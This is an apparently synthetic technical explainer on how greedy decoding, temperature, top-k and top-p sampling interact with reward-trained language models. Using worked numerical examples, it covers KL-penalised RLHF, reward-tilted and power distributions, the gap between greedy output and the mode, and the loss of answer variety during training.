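# Greedy decoding in reward-trained language models: repeatability, variety and reliability

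## How does a language model choose its words, and what does reward training change?

Greedy decoding is the simplest way to generate text from a language model. It chooses the most probable next piece of text at every step. Programmers usually select it by setting a number called the temperature to zero. It involves no random draw, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same answer, and people use it when they test models or want a program to behave the same way twice. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws each piece at random according to the model's probabilities.

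Much of the early research on greedy decoding used models trained only to predict text. The models behind today's chatbots have had much more training, much of it to raise some kind of score. This training changes the probabilities of possible next words, so it can change which word greedy decoding picks, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable one.

### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, explains the arithmetic. The model takes all the text so far (the prompt plus whatever it has already generated) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called softmax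 turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A decoder, a separate piece of code, then picks one token and appends it to the text. The calculation repeats on the longer text until the decoder picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Any randomness comes from how the next word is picked. Under controlled conditions, the same text always produces the same probabilities, so Hydari and Iqbal think it imprecise to call a language model inherently random.

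Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one early difference can change everything after it. In one example, a customer-support program uses a model whose output is a command. The command starts with "lookup_order" in one run and "escalate_case" in another, so the two customers get different treatment.

### The decoders

Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow will be" and only the tokens "sunny", "cold" and "wet" can follow, with logits 2.00, 1.49 and 1.08. Exponentiating the logits gives 7.39, 4.44 and 2.94, and dividing each of these by their total gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

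Greedy decoding returns "sunny" every time. Sampling draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns "sunny" if it falls below 0.5, "cold" if it falls between 0.5 and 0.8, and "wet" otherwise.

Temperature, written T, changes the odds before the draw. It divides every logit zᵢ, so that the probability of token i becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38.

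| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sunny" | 0.500 | 0.658 | 1 |
| "cold" | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0 |
| "wet" | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.49 | 1.23 | 0 |

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that accepts this setting usually treats it as a special case and runs greedy or near-greedy decoding. If two tokens tie for the highest probability, greedy code breaks the tie by a fixed rule, typically by taking the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

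Entropy, in the bottom row, measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for three tokens is 1.58 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the branching factor, or effective number of options. In this example it is 2.8 at T = 1, 2.3 at T = 0.5, and exactly 1 at T = 0.

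Two other common decoders shorten the list of tokens before sampling from it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 1 is greedy decoding. With k = 2, "wet" drops out and the probabilities of the other two tokens rescale to 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.7 it keeps the same two tokens here, but it may keep only one when the model is nearly certain and perhaps hundreds when many words would fit.

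Greedy decoding often misses the most probable complete response, which statisticians call the mode. Suppose "sunny" has probability 0.5 and its best continuation has probability 0.4, while "cold" has probability 0.3 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. The greedy response then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the response starting with "cold" has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Greedy decoding never evaluates the second response because it rules out "cold" at the first step. Checking every possible response is infeasible. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of twenty tokens.

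Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable few at each step. A beam of two would find the 0.27 response above. But *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) treats both greedy and beam search as approximations to the mode, the most probable text, with no guarantee that greedy search reaches it.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the theory of reward training, uses "greedy sampling" to mean something different from greedy decoding. The term there describes a learner that acts on its current estimates without a bonus for exploring, and whose responses are still random.

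### Why sampling became normal for open-ended writing

Highly probable text isn't necessarily good writing. Greedy decoding and beam search both favour probable text, and for a while they were standard. The best-known evidence against them comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019). They had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model with no chat training, continue the openings of web documents, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoder. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times.

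| Source of text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages got stuck repeating themselves. The perplexity column measures how improbable the model finds the text, and by that measure human writing is much less probable per token than greedy output. The repetition therefore can't be explained by the search missing a better, more probable passage. Holtzman and colleagues also found a feedback loop: each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again. They guess that human writing is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious.

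Plain sampling barely repeated itself, but it produced nonsense, because the tens of thousands of improbable tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one. The paper introduced top-p sampling to fix this. On a measure that combined human ratings with statistics, top-p sampling scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for plain sampling.

Translation is somewhat different because the input tightly constrains the output. Wiher and colleagues compared decoders across five kinds of task and found that greedy and beam search work better for such tasks, while sampling works better for story writing. But more search can make translations worse. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) reviews a string of reports of this happening with wider beams, which many researchers blame on a bias towards short sentences. In the extreme case, the model's most probable translation is often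 empty.

All of these experiments predate chat models, so the 73.66% figure may not hold for a modern assistant. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, can also loop under greedy decoding, but their training is very different.

### What the training stages do

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe models that first learn by predicting masked or future words in huge amounts of text. Chat models start by learning to predict future words, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and calendar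 facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

The first of those later stages is instruction tuning. It uses the same next-token objective, but on questions paired with good answers, so the model learns the format.

Next comes the part that gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. People look at pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each response a single number r, and the standard recipe assumes that the chance of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is

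P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A one-point lead therefore gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

In the last stage the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and Lambert lists what too much optimisation against it can produce: repeated text, sudden changes of language, mathematical working that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model where this stage began. The quantity to maximise is

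average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(trained probability / reference probability) over responses from the trained model. It is zero when the two models have identical probabilities, and it grows fast when the trained model puts weight on responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. If training moves the probabilities in the weather example from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the KL is about 0.20 (with natural logarithms), and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.02. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The distribution that best balances reward against this penalty has an exact formula and is called the reward-tilted distribution.

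InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train for the same objective directly on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, which Lambert and his co-workers named "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", can do without the reward model as well. A short program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is right or the generated code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each question several times, the algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same questions.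 The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, so many developers keep only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

Reasoning models get most of their distinctive training this way, and many of their developers drop the KL penalty. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. A correctness check is harder to exploit than a reward model, and removing the penalty gives the model more room to explore. Theorems about KL-penalised training may therefore not apply to reasoning models. Developers often combine correctness checks with reward models. DeepSeek R1, which made the checked-answer method famous, finished with a round of training on both.

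During training, both methods increase the average score of randomly sampled responses. The greedy response counts toward that average only in proportion to its own probability. Training doesn't target it specifically, so if the greedy response is good, that is a side effect of improving the whole distribution.

### Repeatable and reliable

Repeatability means getting the same output when the same request runs again. Reliability means being right, or behaving acceptably, across the inputs and runs that matter. Temperature zero offers repeatability, though people often ask for it because they want reliability.

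A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" a probability of 0.6 on a yes-or-no question. If the correct answer is "yes", sampling is right in 40% of runs, while greedy decoding is wrong in every run. If the probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would be right every time, while sampling would still be wrong in 40% of runs. Greedy decoding can therefore help or hurt, and the consistency of its output doesn't show which. Hydari and Iqbal make the general point that determinism and quality are different things.

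A model can also be reliable without being repeatable. For example, it might explain the same correct diagnosis in ten different wordings over ten runs. For this reason, Hydari and Iqbal separate differences in wording from differences in action. Two different database queries probably aren't interchangeable, even though two phrasings of a refund policy may be.

Sampling can also be repeatable, because its "random" numbers come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called a seed. A sampled response will repeat exactly if the seed, the model, the prompt and the computing conditions all stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, samples from both with the same seed and checks that the outputs match token for token. Greedy decoding also depends on the computing conditions. If a server's arithmetic shifts the logits slightly between runs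 and two tokens are nearly tied, the top token can change, which can change the rest of the answer.

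## What does greedy decoding return from a reward-trained model?

Greedy decoding often returns a reward-trained model's highest-scoring response, because reward training makes high-scoring responses more probable and greedy decoding favors probable ones. It can miss that response because the most probable response doesn't always have the highest reward, and greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable response. An example with four possible responses shows both problems.

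### The distribution that training aims for

Fix one prompt. Write p₀(y) for the probability of a complete response y under the reference model, r(y) for its reward, and q(y) for its probability under some candidate model. Training with a KL penalty of strength β looks for the q that maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p₀(y))

This is the average reward minus the KL penalty, written out in full. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, finds the maximum using only one fact: a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The trick is to write down the answer first:

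p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z just makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p\*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z

Now substitute this into J(q). The p₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p\*)

The first term is the same for every candidate model, and only p\* makes the KL zero, so p\* is the single best candidate. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model output, derives the same formula by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1.

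This p\* is the reward-tilted distribution, which physicists call a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to Dymetman, language-model researchers largely rediscovered a result that control theorists already had in the mid-2000s. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret p\* as the result of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence.

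Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. A reward one point higher multiplies a response's odds relative to the other by exp(1/β), which is about 1.4 when β is 3, 2.7 when β is 1 and 22,026 when β is 0.1.

Suppose the reference model starts its response with token A (probability 0.4) or token B (0.6). A has only one possible completion. B has three, with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 given B. The response starting with A earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β is 3.

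| Response | Reference model | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 1 | 0.482 |
| B, first completion | 0.204 | 0 | 0.176 |
| B, second completion | 0.198 | 0 | 0.171 |
| B, third completion | 0.198 | 0 | 0.171 |

The last column comes from multiplying A's 0.4 by exp(1/3), which is 1.396, to get 0.558. The combined weight of the B responses stays at 0.6. Dividing both weights by their total, 1.158, gives 0.482 for A and 0.518 for B.

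### No penalty, and a vanishing penalty

When β is zero, J is the average reward. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so a model that always returns the highest-reward response is optimal. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is also optimal.

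With any positive β, the optimum stays random, because exp(r/β) is never zero and every response that the reference model could produce remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few responses. That conclusion holds only in the literal sense that no possible response's probability falls to zero. If two responses are equally probable in the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, then at β = 0.05 the worse one is about 485 million times less likely than the better one.

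In the example, a deterministic model would do badly on the penalised objective:

| Way of responding | Average reward | KL from reference | J at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the reference model | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Sampling from the trained model | 0.482 | 0.014 | 0.441 |
| Always returning A | 1 | 0.916 | −1.749 |
| Always returning B's first completion | 0 | 1.590 | −4.769 |

The last row shows the result of greedy decoding from the trained model. B has the higher probability at the first step, 0.518 against 0.482, and its first completion is the most probable of the three. Greedy decoding therefore gets no reward, while sampling gets 0.482 on average. Greedy decoding also has the lowest J in the table. Training set the model's probabilities to maximise J, but that maximum applies when outputs are sampled.

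*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats each decoder as the solution to a maximisation problem over next-token probabilities. Greedy decoding is the version with no penalty term. So a developer can train a model with a penalty that keeps its output random, and a user can then remove that randomness by decoding greedily. At each token, greedy decoding maximises the model's own scores rather than the reward.

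What happens as β shrinks towards zero without reaching it? Compare any response with a best-rewarded one:

p\*(y) / p\*(best) = (p₀(y) / p₀(best)) × exp(−(r(best) − r(y)) / β)

If y has a lower reward, the exponential and y's probability go to zero, but if y ties for best, the exponential stays at 1 and y keeps its reference odds relative to the other top responses. The limit is therefore the reference model with every response below the top reward removed and the rest rescaled. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for finite problems, showing that the limit is unique and is the optimal policy closest in KL to the reference.

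Suppose B's third completion also earned a reward of 1. In the limit, A would then have a probability of 0.4 / 0.598 = 0.669 and the tied B response 0.331. With a penalty of exactly zero, any split between them would be optimal.

Jhaveri and colleagues also study a second route to the limit, which ends with a filter on individual steps. At each step, the filter removes choices that can no longer lead to the top reward and keeps the reference odds among the rest. In this example, the first token's probabilities would stay at 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so greedy decoding would return the B response instead of A. Both responses earn a reward of 1, but the greedy answer depends on which limit the training approaches.

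In either limit, greedy decoding returns a response with the highest reward, because only those responses still have nonzero probability and greedy decoding never chooses a token with zero probability. It may still miss the most probable of the tied responses. For instance, if all four responses earned a reward of 1, the ordinary limit would be the reference model itself, and greedy decoding would return B's first completion, which has probability 0.204, instead of A, which has probability 0.4.

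### The most probable response may not be the best

At an ordinary β, the mode of the trained model is the response with the largest value of

log p₀(y) + r(y)/β

This sum depends on how probable the response was before training and on its reward. A higher-reward response becomes the mode only if its lead in reward is larger than β times the logarithm of how many times less probable it was under the reference model.

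A correct response can start out far less probable than a wrong one, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1, a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Perfect training then multiplies the correct response's odds against the wrong one by 22,026. But if the wrong response was twice as probable at each of 15 tokens and equally probable at the rest, it started out 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as probable, so it is still the more probable response after training.

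The mode is a model's single most probable response. It can be wrong even when the model gives most of its total probability to correct responses, if that probability is divided among many versions and the wrong response has only a few. The mode can therefore be a poor guide to what the model usually produces.

### Greedy decoding can miss the mode

In the A/B example, the mode happens to be the best response. A has probability 0.482, and the most probable B response has probability 0.176. An exact search for the mode would earn the full reward, but greedy decoding fails because it doesn't find the mode.

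It would be easy to blame this on greedy decoding ignoring rewards that come later in the text. For a fully trained model that's wrong. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, uses the token-by-token form of the optimum. For the first token a, it amounts to

p\*(a) = p₀(a) exp(V(a)/β) / Z, where V(a) = β log(average of exp(r/β) over continuations of a)

The average is over the reference model's continuations. V(a), called a soft value, lies between the average reward and the best reward that can follow the token. It is close to the average when β is large and close to the best when β is small. The probability of the first token therefore already depends on later rewards.

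In the example, V is 1 for A and 0 for B. Greedy decoding compares log 0.4 + 1/3 = −0.583 for A with log 0.6 = −0.511 for B, and picks B. This comparison doesn't account for the next step, where B's probability splits three ways and A's doesn't split.

A smaller β fixes this case. A's probability passes one half when β falls below 1/log 1.5, or about 2.47:

| β | Probability of A, and average reward from sampling | Reward from greedy decoding |
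|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.424 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99993 | 1 |

One half is also the threshold in a general theorem from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024). If a model's most probable response has a probability above 1/2, greedy decoding always finds it. Every opening of that response is at least as probable as the whole, so it too has a probability above 1/2. At each step, the next token of the response therefore has more than half of the available probability, so greedy decoding chooses it.

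If the mode's probability is below one half, greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find it. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that some models in this range have a "trap", a locally attractive token that leads greedy decoding away from the mode. In their discussion they call failure certain for models in this range, but their proposition only establishes that models with a trap exist. Greedy decoding can find even a mode with a tiny probability if each of its tokens is the most probable at its step.

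*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) states that greedy decoding can return a response arbitrarily less probable than the mode. If B had a thousand equally probable completions instead of three, the greedy response would have a probability of about 0.0005, while A would still have 0.482. Exact search isn't a practical alternative, since Huang and colleagues show that finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model.

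The one-half rule is most useful for short answers. If every token in a response has probability 0.99, the probability of the whole response drops below one half at the 69th token, so a long chain of reasoning will almost never meet the condition.

### Lowering the temperature is not the same as sharpening whole responses

In the A/B example, a temperature below 1, which falls between ordinary sampling and greedy decoding, makes the rewarded response, A, less likely. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them, which lowers A's probability from 0.482 to 0.464 and raises B's from 0.518 to 0.536.

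The alternative is the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power, then rescales the results once so they sum to 1. With an exponent of 2, A's weight is 0.482² = 0.232, and the three B responses have a combined weight of 0.176² + 0.171² + 0.171² = 0.089. After rescaling, A's probability rises to 0.722.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that low-temperature sampling differs from sampling from the power distribution, and they call the belief that the two are the same a common misconception. At each step, low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the responses that could follow from a token, then raises the total to a power. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete response to a power before adding. For three responses with probabilities 0.176, 0.171 and 0.171, squaring each one and then adding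 gives a much smaller total than squaring their sum. The power distribution therefore favours tokens that lead to a few very probable responses, while low-temperature sampling favours tokens that lead to many less probable ones.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out the size of the gap. Let α be the exponent and let H be the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how spread out the continuations of a token are. For any two candidate tokens a and b,

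(odds of a over b under the power distribution) / (odds under temperature 1/α) = exp((α − 1)(H(b) − H(a)))

In the example, A has one continuation, so H(A) is 0. For B with α = 2, H(B) is −log(0.34² + 0.33² + 0.33²), or 1.098. The exponential of that is 3.0, which matches the ratio between the odds of A over B under the power distribution (2.60) and at temperature 0.5 (0.87). A decoder that uses only next-token probabilities has no access to H, so it can't make the correction.

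The gap grows as the sharpening gets stronger:

| Exponent | Token temperature | A, sharpening each token | A, sharpening whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.722 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.411 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.327 | 0.9999 |
| Limit | Zero | 0 | 1 |

In the zero-temperature limit, sharpening each token's distribution therefore gives the greedy response, while sharpening the distribution over whole responses gives the mode, the most probable response. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) note in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two sharpened distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even when a response is only two tokens long.

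Tomihari and Sato show that if the reward for a response is the logarithm of the model's own probability for it, the reward-tilted distribution is exactly the power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β, which is 2 when β = 1. Training with this reward strengthens whatever responses the model already favours, with no outside check on whether they are correct.

With a separate reward, there are two things to adjust. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study a "tempered and tilted" family of distributions in which the probability of a response is proportional to

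p₀(y)^α × exp(r(y)/β)

Their β is the inverse of the β used here. The exponent α sharpens the reference model, and β controls how much the reward counts. Standard reward training has α = 1. As α grows with β fixed, the distribution concentrates on the reference model's own mode and the reward stops mattering. As β shrinks with α fixed, the distribution concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward.

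Squaring the trained model in the example doubles both α and the weight of the reward, because the square of p₀ exp(r/3) is p₀² exp(2r/3). Doubling only the weight of the reward, with α left at 1, raises A's probability from 0.482 to 0.565. Squaring the reference model with no reward gives A a probability of 0.571. Much of the rise to 0.722 therefore comes from A already being the reference model's most probable response, and would have happened whatever the reward was.

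The danger is that the mode can be a response that earns no reward. If the reward changes so that only B's third completion earns 1, while the reference model and β stay the same, that completion has a probability of 0.256 after training. A no longer earns any reward but is still the mode, at 0.371.

| Average reward | Only A earns 1 | Only B's third completion earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.482 | 0.256 |
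| Token temperature 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.360 |
| Power distribution, exponent 2 | 0.722 | 0.241 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 |
| Exact mode | 1 | 0 |

After training, greedy decoding picks B first (0.629) and then the rewarded completion, which training has raised to a probability of 0.407 among the three. Missing the mode is now an advantage rather than a disadvantage, because greedy decoding returns the rewarded completion instead.

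According to Tomihari and Sato, whole-response sharpening raises the true reward when reward and log-probability have a positive covariance across the model's responses, and lowers it when the covariance is negative. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models meet this condition on real problems, and researchers have tested power sampling on mathematics and code.

### When is the mode the right choice?

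Choosing one response from many possible ones requires some measure of success. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) uses the standard setup, which treats the ideal response Y as a random draw from the model's distribution and defines u(h, Y) as the value of returning h when Y is ideal. The best choice is the h with the highest average value over draws of Y.

If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the average value of h is its probability, so the best choice is the mode. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) also treats choosing the mode as the special case with this measure, often called 0-1 loss.

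For a multiple-choice letter or a yes-or-no answer, 0-1 loss is reasonable. The response is a single token, so greedy decoding finds the mode exactly. But 0-1 loss makes little sense for a paragraph, because a correct explanation that differs from the reference by one comma would count as just as wrong as gibberish. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) concludes that maximising probability is the wrong objective for long text, not just an imperfect one.

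Partial credit can change which response is best. In the original A/B example, A scores highest under 0-1 loss, with 0.482. If the three B responses are near-paraphrases, and returning one when another was ideal scores 0.9, then B's first completion scores 0.176 + 0.9 × 0.342 = 0.484, slightly more than A. With full credit for a paraphrase, it scores 0.518. Greedy decoding returns this completion, so it makes the right choice with either amount of credit.

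But the chosen response still earns a reward of 0. The decision argument assumes that the model's probability for each response is the chance that the response is ideal, which need not be true of a reward-tilted distribution. Such a distribution combines the reference model's probabilities with the reward, in proportions that depend on β. At β = 3 the reference model's probabilities still dominate, so even a sensible measure of success can lead to a response with a reward of 0.

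### When training stops short

Real training runs stop before the optimum, and a neural network may be unable to represent p\* exactly, so the formula for the mode, log p₀(y) + r(y)/β, no longer applies exactly. The one-half rule and the difference between the two kinds of sharpening still apply, because they hold for any model that generates one token at a time.

The identity J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p\*) also holds for models that haven't finished training, so a model falls short of the best possible J by β times its KL from p\*. We can therefore compare imperfect models by J, and at small β a very narrow model can score higher than a broader one.

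Suppose ten correct responses are equally probable in the reference model and make up half of its total probability, and β is 0.01. A model that always returns one of them falls short of the optimum by 0.01 × log 10, or 0.023. A model that returns all ten equally often but gives a wrong answer 5% of the time falls short by about 0.048. If the network can't be both fully varied and fully correct, the model that returns a single response scores higher. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument in general and predicts, qualitatively, that small penalties will push training towards a shrinking set of correct responses. The varied limit described earlier, in which every best response keeps its reference odds, may therefore be out of reach in practice.

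A large penalty can also reduce a model's chance of success. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, and compared the results with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On a task called PantryPlan, β = 0.3 gave a 0.825 chance of at least one success in eight attempts, compared with 0.797 for rehearsal, and a much higher diversity score (0.931 against 0.557). On another task, MathIR, the same β cut the chance of success to 0.207, compared with 0.816 for rehearsal.

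One possible reason, according to the theory, is that even perfect training multiplies the odds of being correct by only 28 when β = 0.3 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the fully trained model still solves it less than 0.3% of the time.

The penalty may also matter less than the formula implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in the RLHF of its time, an explicit KL penalty often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a set distance from its starting point. Two models at the same distance can still rank tokens differently, so knowing β, or even the final KL, isn't enough to predict a greedy answer.

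When training stops early, a small difference in the stopping point can change the greedy reward abruptly. In the original example with β = 1, the finished model would give A a probability of 0.644. If training stops when A has reached 0.49, the average reward from sampling has risen from 0.40 to 0.49, but greedy decoding still returns B and earns 0. A little more training takes A to 0.51, and the greedy reward rises to 1. A developer who tested only greedy answers would see no progress for most of the run and then a sudden success.

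## Why does reward training make answers less varied?

Reward-trained models often give similar answers to the same question even when sampled at temperature 1, so decoding can't fully explain the lack of variety. Training also concentrates most of the probability on a few kinds of answer. Reward training contributes to this because each response is scored separately, with no reward for variety. Instruction tuning, which comes before reward training, often contributes more.

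### Nothing in the reward asks for variety

A reward model scores an answer without information about what else the language model would have written. Someone who asks for five story ideas wants five different ones, but if the reward model scores each idea separately, five copies of the best idea get the highest total.

Without a KL penalty, any mixture of equally rewarded answers is optimal, but in practice training tends to drift towards a single one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show why in a simplified setting, where the model has one logit for each possible final answer and training follows the gradient of the average reward. For any two answers i and j,

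d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here a is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the equation multiplies it by each answer's probability, so the more probable answer's lead grows. Training reinforces that answer more often because it appears more often in the samples.

Suppose correct answers X and Y start with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has the other 0.5. Solving the equation gives:

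| Chance of a correct answer | X | Y | Odds of X over Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.623 | 0.277 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.819 | 0.171 | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.927 | 0.072 | 12.8 |

X and Y earn the same reward throughout training. Most of the variety is lost late, when accuracy can barely improve further, so stopping at 90% accuracy preserves much of it.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call this collapse inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm. Under natural gradient ascent, a standard alternative, the log odds change at a rate equal to the difference in reward, so X and Y would stay at 1.5 to 1. The theorem also covers only the objective without a KL penalty. But the effect does occur with ordinary algorithms. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a program to move around a grid, where it could finish at either of two places with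 equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The program found both places early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for randomness.

### What the KL penalty protects

The KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to its more varied starting point. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that it often fails to do this even when training works perfectly. They find that the distribution perfect training aims for, called the reward-tilted distribution, is often narrow itself.

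One reason is that developers use weak penalties. Take two responses that were equally probable before training and whose rewards differ by 0.1:

| β | Odds of the better response after perfect training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. A reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, and a gap of 0.1 may reflect only that it scores certain phrasing higher. When β is this small, such gaps almost entirely determine which answers the trained model gives. Human raters' preference for familiar-sounding text adds to the problem.

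Correctness checks avoid this by giving every right answer the same reward, but equal rewards keep the relative probabilities of those answers the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If that model reaches the right answer by a common method 10% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, perfect training would remove all the errors and leave the two methods at about 91% and 9%.

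When responses differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one ends up more probable. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case where a response with reward 0.75 started out about 6.7 times as probable as one with reward 1. The formula predicts that the higher-reward response will become the more probable one when β falls below 0.132, and in their runs the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

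*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalty keeps every response possible. These results are compatible with that proof because a possible response can still be extremely rare. At β = 0.001, a response that scores 0.1 lower than another that was equally likely before training has a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

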